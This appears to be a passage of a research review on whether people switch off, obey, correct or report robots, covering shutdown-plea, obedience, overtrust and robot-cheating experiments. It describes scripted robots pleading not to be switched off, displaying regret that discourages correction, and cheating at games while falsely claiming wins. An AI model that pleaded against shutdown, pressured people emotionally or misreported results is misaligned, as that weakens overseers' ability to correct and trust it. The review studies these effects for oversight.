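The iCat and the Nao have faces and can talk. In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) used an industrial robot arm that had no face and did not speak. Forty students each spent about two minutes sorting screws by length while the arm leaned in, scanned the table and nodded, as if it were following their work. The researcher then asked them to press the power switch so that the arm would not overheat. For half the students, all the motors cut out at once, as they usually do in robots, and the arm went limp. For the other half, the arm slowly folded in on itself before the motors stopped.

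Of the 20 students who saw the arm go limp, 17 described it in negative terms, such as "dead" or "dying". Of the 20 who saw it fold, 17 used calmer terms, saying, for example, that it was going to sleep. Eighteen of the students who saw it go limp thought the movement needed redesigning, compared with four of the others. Several suggested the arm should fold up slowly, although they had not seen the version that did.

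Oberlender and Erel studied how the students interpreted the shutdown, not whether they hesitated or refused to carry it out. The arm collapsed only after the students had pressed the switch. A person who has watched a machine "die" might be slower to press the switch next time, but each student pressed it only once. The researchers also acknowledge that students may have told the interviewer what they thought the interviewer wanted to hear.

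The arm had no face, but Oberlender and Erel had designed its movements to look like a greeting and like interest, and had checked in a pilot study with 15 people that they came across that way. An arm that welds car doors in a factory makes no such gestures. No group of students switched off an arm that had kept still until then, so the experiment can't show whether people would say that an ordinary factory robot had died.

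Students rated the folding arm as more animate than the limp one (3.1 against 2.7 on average), although its shutdown upset them less. This does not fit well with the idea that people hesitate because a robot seems alive. People may be fairly comfortable switching off a lifelike machine if the shutdown looks like falling asleep. They can also mourn a machine that has no body. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) describes users grieving over AI companions that companies had changed or withdrawn.

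### Pity and other reasons for leaving it on

A volunteer might leave a robot on out of pity. But they might also be curious about what it will do next, afraid of breaking it, or trying to give the experimenter the right result. Or they might see no reason not to, since it does no harm. Horstmann and colleagues asked the 14 people who had left the robot on to explain their decision in writing. Some gave more than one reason:

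| Reason | People |
| --- | --- |
| Felt sorry for the robot | 8 |
| Did not want to act against its will | 6 |
| Had a free choice | 3 |
| Wondered whether it would go on interacting | 2 |
| Was afraid of doing something wrong | 2 |
| Was surprised by the objection | 1 |

Pity and respect for the robot's wishes account for 14 of the 22 answers, which is good evidence that people reacted to what the robot seemed to feel or want. It doesn't show that they believed it could feel or want anything, so the answers are consistent with both the media equation and mind perception. The researchers reported reasons only for people who left the robot on, and some of the 71 who tried to switch it off may have felt just as sorry for it.

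Curiosity explains why people delay switching off a robot better than it explains why some leave it on. Someone who wants to know what the robot will say next can wait ten seconds, find out, and then press the button. The plea delayed people who were keen on technology more than others, although the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08). Horstmann and colleagues suggest that enthusiasts were waiting to see what would happen. If so, the delay should shrink once people have heard the plea a few times, but none of these experiments had the same person hear it twice.

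All of Horstmann's volunteers faced the same unfamiliar robot with the same button, and nearly everyone who heard no plea tried to press it, so nervousness about handling the robot can't by itself explain the 13 who left it on. But the plea may have added a new fear of doing something wrong, because volunteers could have taken the robot's statement that it was scared it would not "brighten up again" as a warning about a fault.

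That worry may have been more common in the experiment by Őrsi and colleagues. In interviews afterwards, 27 of the 106 students described feeling uncertain, and six felt out of their depth, including one who had been afraid of ruining the robot. If fear of damage held people back, telling them in the instructions that the robot restarts normally should solve the problem, though it would help less if they hesitated because switching it off felt cruel.

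The wish to please the experimenter is harder to rule out, because it could make volunteers either more or less willing to switch the robot off. A volunteer who hears a robot beg may guess that the plea is the point of the experiment and play along. The people running the study supply the robot's lines, so a volunteer who is asked to switch the robot off and then hears it object might reasonably wonder which request the experimenter meant.

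But people tend to follow an experimenter's instructions, even unpleasant ones. Horstmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which every participant obeyed an instruction to destroy a small robot with a hammer. A participant who wanted to please the experimenter would therefore normally switch the robot off, which makes it more striking that a third of the participants in Őrsi's experiment didn't. None of Horstmann's 14 mentioned the experimenter's wishes, but they may have been unaware of that influence or unwilling to admit it.

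The low stakes are the study's most serious limitation for anyone interested in oversight. The volunteers had nothing to gain by switching the Nao off, so even someone who thought there was only a one-in-a-hundred chance that it could suffer had no reason to take that chance. The three people who said they had a free choice may have reasoned this way.

Neither the iCat nor the Nao was doing anything wrong when it begged to stay on, so we can't tell from these experiments how people would respond if the robot were about to injure someone or were spending their money. They might ignore the plea and press the button at once, or they might hesitate for the same ten seconds. That delay is harmless when a robot is sitting on a table but could be too long when it is moving towards a person.

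## Do people obey a robot that gives orders?

A robot that gives orders relies on authority, rather than on pity as a robot that begs to stay on does. Obeying it is a failure of oversight if people ought to refuse the order. Between about 40% and 90% of people did what a machine told them to, depending on the task. In direct comparisons, people obeyed a human at least as often as a machine, and usually more often. It is harder to tell whether people were obeying the robot or the scientists who had put it in charge.

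### Milgram's experiment

In the early 1960s Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, told 40 men that they were helping with a study of learning. Each man was to give a "learner" in another room an electric shock for every wrong answer, raising the voltage each time to a maximum of 450. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. When a man hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on, more firmly each time. Sixty-five per cent of the men continued to the maximum voltage.

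Obedience varied widely across the versions of Milgram's experiment. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) pooled 21 of them, with 740 people, in *Meta-Milgram* and found that 43.6% gave the maximum shock. Obedience depended on, among other things, how legitimate the experimenter seemed, how firmly he gave orders, and how far he was from the participant. A robot could stand close and give firm orders but still not seem like a legitimate authority.

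Many of Milgram's participants became extremely distressed, so ethics boards no longer allow the full procedure. Burger (2007), in *Replicating Milgram*, got permission for a version that stops at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out. In Milgram's data, 79% of those who went past that point continued to 450 volts, so people's behaviour at 150 volts is a fair guide to what they would do later. Burger also screened out anyone the procedure might harm. According to *The Psychologist*, 70% of the volunteers were willing to go past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% in the 1960s.

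Slater and colleagues (2006) used a virtual learner, and several other teams have replaced the shocks with tedious work. Such work harms nobody, but almost everyone eventually wants to stop, and that is when an experimenter's authority matters.

### Eighty minutes of renaming files

Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, told volunteers at the University of Manitoba that a machine-learning system needed large numbers of examples. Their task was to change file extensions from .jpg to .png by hand, in batches that grew from 10 files to 5,000. The researchers told them twice aloud and once in writing that they could leave whenever they felt they had done enough.

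The experimenter was a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat for half the volunteers and a Nao robot with a childlike voice for the rest. The researchers introduced the robot as having advanced artificial intelligence, but a hidden person controlled it. Both experimenters were called Jim.

The World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014), which two of the researchers wrote, lists what Jim said when someone tried to quit. The first reply was "Please continue. We need more data." If the volunteer persisted, Jim said that there still wasn't enough data, then that it was essential to go on, and finally, "The experiment requires that you continue." The session ended only if the volunteer still wanted to quit after all four replies. If a volunteer gave in and later tried to quit again, Jim started over from the first reply.

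After 80 minutes, 12 of the 14 people with the human experimenter (86%) were still there, compared with 6 of the 13 with the robot (46%). Because the groups were so small, the true gap could be anywhere from about 4 to 65 percentage points by Newcombe's method. The man probably had more authority than the robot, but the experiment can't show how much more.

Volunteers argued with the robot and proposed compromises, though the researchers had expected them to ignore it. Many reminded it that they were free to leave, then carried on renaming files. Some said afterwards that they had thought it might be broken. According to Vice's *A Robot Made Me Do It*, 76% considered the robot a legitimate authority but found it hard to say why. Volunteers were also ruder to it than to the man, and sometimes swore.

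These volunteers knew they were allowed to stop, but about half of them didn't. Telling staff that they may overrule a machine could fail in the same way, particularly if the machine argues with them.

Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, repeated the experiment in Poland and found a smaller gap, with 63% of people obeying the robot and 75% the human. The robot, a Pepper, urged people on if they showed reluctance, for instance by pausing for more than ten seconds. People working under the robot renamed 224 files on average, compared with 355 under the human, according to SWPS University, where the researchers work. They took an average of 82 seconds per file, compared with 23 under the human.

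Renaming a file doesn't take 82 seconds, so some people must have paused for long stretches. Counting who stayed to the end doesn't separate those who obeyed from those who stayed but did very little, neither refusing the order nor really obeying it.

### Were they obeying the robot or the scientists?

Volunteers in these experiments had agreed to help researchers, who had put the robot in charge. The volunteers may have kept working because they thought the researchers wanted the files. Cormier and colleagues raised this possibility themselves. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* quotes them as saying that people may shift the role of authority from the robot to a person.

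Some of the volunteers' behaviour supports this. When the robot said it was notifying the lead researcher that the session was over, several looked nervous or guilty, and one begged it not to tell him. Those who thought the robot was broken kept working, though they can hardly have trusted its judgement.

The gap in obedience between the man and the robot doesn't show whether people were responding only to the researchers' authority. The same researchers were in charge of both, but a man in a lab coat looks like one of them and a Nao looks like their equipment, so people may have associated the man more closely with that authority.

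The Manitoba group later compared robots with different bodies in *Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016). They also varied whether the robot seemed to act by itself or under remote control. They found no effect of either on obedience. The obedience rate was 38% for a disc-shaped robot like a Roomba and 50% for a computer server that could make sounds and flash lights, compared with 46% for the Nao.

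People obeyed a metal box no less than the Nao, and they obeyed a robot no more when they knew it was under remote control. This is evidence against the explanations that people obeyed the Nao because it seemed like a person or because they were really obeying a human operator, but the groups were too small to rule out either. An earlier report on these robots, from 2015, covered only 32 people across three machines, so a difference of 12 percentage points between two of them amounts to one or two people. Geiskkovitch and colleagues suggest that how much authority the machine seems to have matters more.

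An animated figure can also get people to do things they would rather not do. In Schneeberger and colleagues (2019), either an avatar or a human on a video call gave people up to 18 increasingly embarrassing tasks, such as galloping like a horse. About 45% of each group completed all 18. The human was also on a screen, so may have had less authority than someone in the room. Researchers again designed the tasks, so the same objection applies.

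Another way to test the objection is to weaken the connection with science. In *Doubting the power of prestige*, Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025) did this with a 150-volt version of Milgram's experiment that used human experimenters. They ran some sessions at a university and others elsewhere, and described the study as either science or marketing. Neither the location nor the description made a significant difference, and obedience was close to what Milgram had found.

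Respect for science therefore probably doesn't fully explain obedience in this kind of experiment. But people who sign up for a marketing study have still agreed to help whoever is running it. Repeating the comparison with a robot would show whether its authority holds up as well when the study isn't scientific.

### Electric shocks on a robot's orders

In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) replaced Milgram's experimenter with a humanoid robot. Twenty participants took orders from the robot and 20 from a professor, while the learner sat in the next room. Each participant had ten buttons to press, the last marked 150 volts. Eighteen people in each group (90%) pressed all ten.

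Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports that both people who defied the robot stopped at the eighth button, while those who defied the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth. Maj believes this is the first study to show that people will hurt another person on a robot's orders.

The identical rates don't show that the robot had as much authority as the professor. With 20 people per group, the data are consistent with a true difference of up to about 21 percentage points in either direction. The procedure may also produce too much obedience to reveal a difference in authority. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025), 36 of 40 people in the standard version went to 150 volts, which is again 90%. If that many people press every button in the ordinary procedure, a robot is unlikely to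 be obeyed much less unless it has almost no authority.

| Experiment | Task | Obeyed the robot | Obeyed the human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cormier and colleagues | Renaming files for up to 80 minutes | 46% | 86% |
| Maj and colleagues | Renaming files | 63% | 75% |
| Grzyb and colleagues | Shocks up to 150 volts | 90% | 90% |

More people obeyed the robot in the shock experiment than in the file-renaming experiment, probably mainly because the shock procedure gave them fewer occasions to want to stop. The results therefore don't show that people are more willing to shock a stranger for a robot than to rename files for one. Someone who has been renaming files for an hour has wanted to stop many times, and the robot has to persuade them to continue each time. The shock experiment has only ten small steps. In Burger's procedure the learner doesn't protest until 150 volts, so if the Polish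 researchers followed it closely, most people reached the last button before they had much reason to refuse.

The two procedures also define obedience differently. Burger's 70% were willing to continue after hearing the learner protest, and the 90% in the Polish study pressed the tenth button. In the file experiment, people counted as obedient only if they lasted the full 80 minutes. Its scripted replies may have helped the experimenter, because people had to refuse several times in a row to quit, but they helped the man far more than the robot.

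The presence of another person could also matter, because a learner behind the wall gives people a moral reason to stop and a task involving file names does not. Yet people obeyed the robot more in the experiment with the learner, which again suggests that few of them had reached the point of wanting to refuse.

The experiments also took place a decade apart, in different countries. But the Polish file experiment came from the same university as the shock experiment, and its robot also did worse than a human, though by a smaller margin than in Manitoba. The choice of task therefore probably explains part of the difference. Haring and colleagues also found that people gave up sooner on a dull task with a robot coach than with a human one.

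### Orders without a scientist in sight

Researchers at the University of Technology Sydney tried to keep their own presence from influencing people, so they recruited nobody in advance. On two Sunday afternoons they stationed a PR2, a large wheeled robot with two arms, in front of one of a building's main exits. The robot told people on their way out that the exit was closed and they should use the other one, 30 metres away. People had room to walk around the robot and press the button that opened the door.

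At first the robot held up a sign saying that the exit was closed, and 29 of 37 people (78%) went to the other door. In a second version it had no sign, but made itself taller and spread its arms when someone kept coming. People found this robot more aggressive, and 29 of 48 (60%) obeyed it. The aggression or the missing sign may have made people less likely to obey, but the difference could also be due to chance.

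In this experiment, the people who obeyed the robot guard rated it slightly higher for human-likeness than those who did not (2.74 out of 5 against 2.55), but the difference was far from significant (p = 0.30). *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) nevertheless describes the experiment as showing that people comply more often with a robot guard that they see as more human-like.

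The people in Sydney weren't knowingly obeying a scientist, but they may have been obeying the building's management, since whoever put a robot there to guard the door was presumably entitled to close it. The researchers didn't test a human guard or a sign on its own, either of which might have turned away just as many people. Obeying was also easy, since it meant a detour of only 30 metres and avoided an argument with the robot.

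To separate the robot from the experiment, Faber and colleagues sent in their robotic table only once the students thought they had finished. But the students were still in the laboratory waiting for their course credits, and could reasonably have assumed that the table belonged to the people who would award the credits. The table also asked for a favour, which is easier to agree to than an order.

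A robot could also contradict the scientists, as the Nao did in the experiment by Őrsi and colleagues, but that robot pleaded as if frightened rather than giving orders. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* also mentions an experiment in which people were more likely to comply with a robot if they thought it had more authority than the experimenter. This suggests that people consider a robot's rank, but that rank may come from the researchers.

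Aroyo and colleagues (2018) asked people to assess the teaching abilities of an android that looked like Hiroshi Ishiguro, a well-known Japanese professor. The android made 14 requests that became morally harder to accept, and repeated them more insistently if people held back. People complied even with some requests that they considered immoral. It is especially hard to rule out here that the android borrowed Ishiguro's authority, so the result is weak evidence about whether people would obey a lifelike robot with an unknown face.

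Saunderson and Nejat found that Pepper persuaded people better as a helper than as the researcher in charge. This does not by itself show that people resist a robot's authority, because the two groups differed in more than Pepper's role. When Pepper was in charge, Saunderson "wasn't even in the room", according to Popular Science. According to the University of Toronto, Saunderson distinguishes formal authority, which comes from a role such as boss or teacher, from real authority, which is control over decisions such as rewards and punishments.

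The helper may have been more persuasive because a scientist was there to vouch for it. If so, the result supports the objection that people defer to the humans behind the robot. Pepper was also making suggestions, not giving orders. People who rejected its suggestions may have trusted their own memory more, without meaning to defy anyone.

None of these experiments made all the comparisons needed to separate the robot's authority from the researchers'. An experiment that did would have a robot and a human give the same order, sometimes with the researchers' backing and sometimes against their known wishes. If people obeyed the robot only when the researchers backed it, its authority would come from them. If people obeyed it against the researchers' wishes, and more often when it had a face than when it was a box with lights, that would be good evidence that a lifelike body has some authority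 of its own.

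## Do people catch and correct a lifelike robot's mistakes?

People often follow a robot's bad directions, even when they watched it fail a few minutes earlier. Few experiments have compared lifelike robots with plain ones, so it is less certain that people let more mistakes go uncorrected when the robot is lifelike.

### Counting the errors that people catch

Suppose an overseer checks 100 recommendations from a robot, 10 of which are wrong. A careful overseer rejects eight of the wrong ones but also seven good ones. A deferential overseer rejects only one wrong recommendation and accepts the other 99.

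| | Careful overseer | Deferential overseer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Good recommendations accepted | 83 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
| Overall accuracy | 91% | 91% |
| Share of errors caught | 80% | 10% |

The two overseers would look equally good to a manager who checked only their accuracy. Someone who accepted everything unread would be right as often as the robot, which is 90% of the time here and would be 99% if the robot made only one error in a hundred. As the robot improves, accuracy therefore becomes a worse measure of whether anyone is checking its work.

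The two kinds of mistake also rarely do equal harm. If letting an error through does ten times as much harm as rejecting a good recommendation, the careful overseer's two missed errors and seven needless rejections add up to 27 units of harm, compared with 90 for the deferential overseer.

Some errors are hard to spot even without the robot's advice, so automation bias explains only part of a low catch rate. If people get six of the ten cases right alone but only one right with the advice, the advice accounts for five of their nine errors. To find out whether a face adds to the bias, a researcher would have to compare catch rates for the same robot with and without a face.

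Few robot experiments do all of this. Many give each person one chance to go along with the robot, then count how many people do.

### A guide robot in a fire alarm

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested whether people would follow a robot in an emergency after seeing it perform badly. A brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each participant to a meeting room to fill in a survey. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a hidden researcher controlled the robot and, to make it look unreliable, had it lead some people into the wrong room first and go round in circles. While the participant sat behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm.

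When participants opened the door, they saw smoke and the robot, which was now lit up and pointing its arms towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs instead marked the doorway they had come in through. All 26 people followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it get lost.

With only 13 people in that group, the true share who would refuse to follow the robot could be as high as about 25%. But if the robot's poor performance had led half of all people to refuse, the chance of all 13 following it would have been about one in 8,000.

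Another 16 volunteers took part in small follow-up tests. In some of these, the robot stopped moving on the way to the room and an experimenter said that it had broken down. In another, the robot pointed towards a dark room during the emergency. Furniture blocked the room's entrance, but most people still didn't leave the way they had come in. Across all the versions, about 95% of people didn't overrule the robot, and either followed it or stood beside it.

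Georgia Tech reports that people questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. Afterwards, most participants said they had followed it because it knew more than they did, or because nobody would have programmed it to lead people astray, a reason that reflects trust in the robot's makers.

In the main experiment, following the robot was not clearly a mistake. The smoke was in the hallway that led to the familiar exit, and the robot pointed to a real exit in another direction, so a sensible person might have gone that way without the robot. Following the robot to the dark room would be a much clearer mistake, but only a handful of people faced that situation.

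The researchers had doubts about realism too. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists some of them: participants may have known they weren't in danger, followed the robot to be polite, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. The last doubt also applies to the experiments on obeying a robot's orders.

However, real danger could make people defer to a robot more. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, describes people in emergencies as tense, confused and likely to react to a robot without considering how well it performs. Wagner, who worked on the fire alarm experiment, also warns that researchers can't assume laboratory results will carry over to real emergencies.

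Some evidence suggests that danger affects people's trust in a faulty robot. In an earlier guidance task, Robinette (2015) found that trust fell significantly after a single robot failure. People in virtual environments also declined to follow a robot that had failed. Ullrich and colleagues (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, suggest that people trust a faulty robot more when they feel in danger, perhaps because they shift responsibility onto it. But the fire alarm study differed from the virtual studies in other ways too. For instance, the robot was physically present, and people had to decide on the spot.

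The participants also had few other cues about where to go, because each was alone, with no colleagues or fire warden to follow. In a later computer simulation, about 78% of people followed a crowd rather than a guide robot when the two went in opposite directions. The fire alarm experiment also did not test whether people would follow a person, or an illuminated arrow, to the same exit. If everyone would have followed the arrow too, the result would reflect how people behave in smoke more than how they respond to robots.

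A newer experiment deals with several of these objections. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (2023), by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, describes a virtual building that participants first explore freely, learning that they may leave by any exit. The robot then makes two obvious navigation errors before a gunman attacks. One group sees a human-like robot and another a less human-like one, and both robots try to lead people towards the gunman. For a third group, the robot powers down, which shows what people do without its advice. The researchers say that participants take the attack seriously, but the paper describes the method without reporting what share of people followed each robot.

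The original guide robot had arms for pointing but wasn't designed to resemble a person, so the study is weak evidence about lifelike robots. All 26 people followed the robot, so a face could not have increased that number.

### Odd requests in a friend's home

*Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which 40 people, aged 19 to 60, each came to a house, supposedly to meet a friend for lunch, and found only the friend's robot there. The robot worked properly with some participants, but with others it misread their selections and sometimes drove off in the wrong direction.

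The robot then made four unusual requests. It asked the participant to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, and pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe. Finally, it gave them the password to the friend's account. Participants trusted the faulty robot less, but most people in both groups complied, at similar rates.

This is stronger evidence than the fire alarm experiment that people act against their own judgement, because there was no smoke and the participants had time to think. One wrote that the request seemed odd but "did not question the decision". The researchers classed the answers of 26 of the 40 participants (65%) as "autopilot", meaning that they were just following instructions. Six (15%) expressed regret.

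In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem and colleagues report that the type of request significantly affected participants' compliance, including whether they could undo the result. The requests included opening a laptop, which can be closed again, and pouring orange juice into a plant pot, which can't be undone. This suggests that people check a robot's request more carefully when a mistake would be permanent, even if they don't do so after seeing the robot fail.

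In *Would You Trust a (Partially) (Faulty) Robot?*, a student project, Kannan, Yu and colleagues found that people hesitated to throw a full bottle of dish soap in the trash on a faulty robot's advice, and often looked to the researchers for confirmation. However, the groups were tiny, and the differences in trust between them were not significant.

As in the fire alarm experiment, some people may have been cooperating with the researchers. Eight of Salem's 40 participants (20%) said they had complied because they were in an experiment, or that they wouldn't normally do such things. The researchers think the true number may be higher, since they never asked directly. Some participants also saw the robot as an extension of its programmer. A few may have assumed that the robot was passing on their friend's wishes, since a guest can't be sure that a friend wants to keep the letters.

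Salem and colleagues compared a faulty robot with a working one but didn't vary how lifelike the robot looked, so their result doesn't show that its appearance affected people's compliance. People have also followed text-only assistants after repeated failures.

### Does human-likeness add to the bias?

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, came closer to measuring how often people catch a robot's mistakes. In their first experiment, 135 people played the part of a drone operator. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to identify it as enemy or civilian from memory. A human-like robot then agreed or disagreed at random, but participants did not know its responses were random. They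 could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

People's first answers were right 72.1% of the time. When the robot disagreed, they changed 58.3% of their answers, and accuracy fell to 53.8%. From these figures it is possible to estimate how many of the robot's errors they caught. Let *c* be the share of right answers that people abandoned when the robot disagreed, and *w* the share of wrong ones. Then

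0.721*c* + 0.279*w* = 0.583

0.721(1 − *c*) + 0.279*w* = 0.538

which gives *c* ≈ 0.53 and *w* ≈ 0.72. (This assumes that first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot went on to disagree, which is reasonable because it disagreed at random.) So people caught only about 47% of the robot's wrong objections, though they had got every one of those cases right before it spoke. They did show some judgement, since they gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones.

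The robot had told participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. Following its advice could still be reasonable, because they were only about 55% confident in their first answers on average, and a second opinion is useful if you think the adviser is better than chance. The experiment also didn't include a human adviser or written advice for comparison, so participants might have deferred to any second opinion.

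About half of the participants saw the robot in the room, and the rest saw it projected on a screen. This made no difference to how often they changed their answers. In a second experiment, the researchers varied how human-like the on-screen robots were. People trusted the most human-like robot modestly more than the least human-like one, but whichever robot they saw, they reversed most of the decisions it disagreed with. Human-likeness seems to have slightly increased a bias that was already large.

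Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent changed their minds more often, which fits the idea that people defer to a machine they expect to be competent. But participants gave these ratings after the task, so some may have rated the robot highly because they had just followed it.

The random adviser never got better or worse, and participants received no feedback on who was right. *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) reports three experiments in which a computer, an avatar or a human gave people advice that gradually became less reliable. People's trust fell less when the adviser was more human-like, and the difference was greater when they were less certain.

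De Visser and colleagues call this "trust resilience". It may be good when an adviser makes one mistake and then recovers. But the advisers in their study were getting worse, so people needed to lose trust in order to start catching the errors. If a human-like face slows that loss of trust, the errors can do harm for longer.

However, de Visser and colleagues also found that most of the difference between the advisers disappeared when the advisers tried to repair trust in a human-like way. A plain computer that acts as if it regrets its mistakes may therefore keep people's trust about as well as a human-like avatar does. If so, a machine's response to an error could affect trust as much as its appearance does.

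A face might affect trust in an industrial robot differently. The advisers' answers in de Visser's study got worse gradually, so people could excuse each bad one as an exception. When a robot arm visibly fails at a physical job, the failure is harder to excuse. If a face had led workers to expect more of the arm, their trust might fall further than it would with a faceless arm, as the expectation explanation predicts.

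A face could also weaken oversight without affecting trust, by drawing a worker's gaze away from the task. Someone looking at a robot's eyes may not see that its gripper has picked up the wrong part. If so, removing the face or moving it closer to the gripper might help.

### Apologies and second chances

In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) tested whether a robot can win back trust after making a mistake. They studied 30 students working with a four-legged robot that had an arm, a speaker and a small screen showing a dog-like face. The students built a wall of foam bricks while the robot fetched bricks in one task and counted those left in storage in the other. In each task, the robot first succeeded and showed a happy face. It then failed, showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

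The students rated their trust from 0 to 100 after each event:

| Moment | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a pause to reflect | 65.2 | 61.0 |

In the fetching task, the students' trust ratings fell by 19.5 points after the failure and rose by 8.6 after the apology, recovering 44% of the loss. In the counting task, they recovered 38%.

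Every student saw the apology, so the experiment can't show how much trust would have returned without it. The students may have calmed down on their own, or answered differently because they were filling in the same questionnaire again. The robot always used its face and voice together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

On individual questions, students' ratings of the robot's warmth and communication returned to the high 70s after the apology in the fetching task, but their ratings of its competence recovered only to the low 60s. They seem to have liked the robot again without fully believing that it could do the job. That is fairly reasonable, because an apology gives no evidence that the robot will do better.

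Whether trust repair is good depends on the fault. Suppose a robot fetches the right part 90% of the time, but after one failure a worker thinks it succeeds only 60% of the time. An apology that raises the worker's estimate to 75% brings it closer to the truth. But if a damaged sensor caused the failure and the robot now succeeds only 40% of the time, the same apology moves the estimate further from the truth. Mazzola and colleagues use the term "justified trust" for confidence in a machine whose abilities meet people's expectations and which communicates enough for them to understand its behaviour. A worker can't tell from a robot's sad face whether the sensor works, but can check a message saying that the sensor has failed or been replaced.

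The robot's failures in the brick experiment were scripted, so there was no true error rate to compare with the students' trust. Some students preferred explanations or immediate action to an apology. Naderi and colleagues suggest that a robot reporting a count could show a photograph of the bricks, which would let the worker catch a miscount as well as regain trust in the robot.

The timing of a robot's attempt to regain trust also matters. In a simulated office evacuation with 319 participants, a robot that had made a mistake apologised, promised to do better or gave people further reasons to trust it. Each approach could restore trust if the robot used it when asking people to follow it again, but not if it did so immediately after the mistake. This is worrying for oversight because the robot can influence people just as they are deciding whether to rely on it, even if nobody has fixed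 the fault.

A robot's reaction to its own error can also restore too much trust. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot made an obvious error and reacted with human-like emotion in its face and voice. People found it more trustworthy than a neutral version that had made no error. The proposed explanation is that noticing and reacting to a mistake made the robot seem intelligent. Detecting one's own errors is a real advantage, but a scripted reaction doesn't show that a robot can do this.

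A display of regret may stop people from telling a robot that it did badly. Robohub describes a study with BERT2, a humanoid kitchen assistant that dropped an egg and looked sorry. Many participants later hesitated to say no to it, apparently because they expected it to look upset again. One complained of emotional blackmail, and another lied to it. They had all seen the mistake, so their reluctance was less like automation bias than like the reluctance of the volunteers who left a pleading Nao robot switched on.

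After one failure and apology, 90% of the students with the four-legged robot said they would give it another chance at a similar task, but only 63% did after two. Some of those who refused said two errors in two simple tasks showed the robot wasn't reliable enough for construction work.

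## Do people report a robot that misbehaves?

Researchers have studied reporting a robot far less than switching one off or correcting it, and most of the evidence is indirect. In the closest experiment, 59% of people kept a sociable robot's secret when the experimenter asked them about it directly. Other experiments tested whether people object to a robot's misconduct or blame the robot for it, but not whether they would tell its operator.

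### What reporting requires

Before reporting a machine, a person has to notice what it did, judge that it was wrong, and hold someone responsible. They must also accept some social discomfort, such as an awkward moment in front of the machine or the risk of looking foolish to the person they tell.

A report needs all four steps, so small drops at each step compound. Suppose that 80% of people get past each step. Then 0.8⁴, or about 41%, would report. If a lifelike form reduced each figure to 70%, the share would fall to 0.7⁴, or about 24%, a loss of about two in five reports. Most of the experiments described here are too small to detect a ten-point drop at a single step.

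A lifelike robot might make people more indignant about its cheating but also more embarrassed to complain.

### Cheating or malfunction?

In *No Fair!!* (Short, Hart and colleagues, 2010), a humanoid robot called Nico played rock-paper-scissors with people. Hart's lecture slides, *Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*, describe three versions of the game. The robot played fairly with some people. With others, it announced in three rounds that it had won when it had lost or tied. In the third version, it made the same false announcement and changed its hand to the winning shape. People thought the robot was malfunctioning when it only made the false announcement, but thought it was cheating when it also changed its hand.

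The robot claimed an undeserved win either way, but people could report it differently depending on whether they think it malfunctioned or cheated. Someone who sees a malfunction may mention it to a technician or ignore it, while someone who sees cheating has a reason to warn other people. A chatbot can't cheat by changing its hand, so if the result carries over, people may excuse its false statements as glitches.

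People also react more strongly when a robot's cheating makes them lose. In an experiment by Litoiu and colleagues (2015), a robot cheated to win, to lose or to tie. According to Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues (2020), in *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*, people were most likely to see the robot as an agent, something that acts on intentions, when it cheated to win. If reporting follows the same pattern, users will report a robot less often when it cheats on their behalf than when it cheats them.

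Yasuda and colleagues compared cheating with other bad behaviour. Eighty people each played 30 rounds against a Nao robot that a hidden person controlled. On two of the occasions when it lost, the robot changed its hand to win, insulted the player, swore or, in the control group, stopped to stretch its hand. The researchers then worked out how much of each person's talking fell in those two rounds:

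| Robot's behaviour | Average share of words spoken in the two rounds |
| --- | --- |
| Cheated | 35.5% |
| Insulted the player | 15.1% |
| Swore | 10.1% |
| Stretched its hand | 6.5% |

The two rounds made up 6.7% of the game, so people in the control group talked no more than usual during them. Cheating prompted far more words than stretching or swearing, but the difference between cheating and insults fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Swearing and insults were more likely to amuse people, while cheating tended to anger, confuse or surprise them.

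But people said these words to the robot, which is not the same as reporting it. Complaining to the robot could even replace reporting if people feel better afterwards. The questionnaire after the game asked whether anything about the robot's behaviour had seemed unusual, so the complaints people wrote there don't show that they would have raised the matter unprompted.

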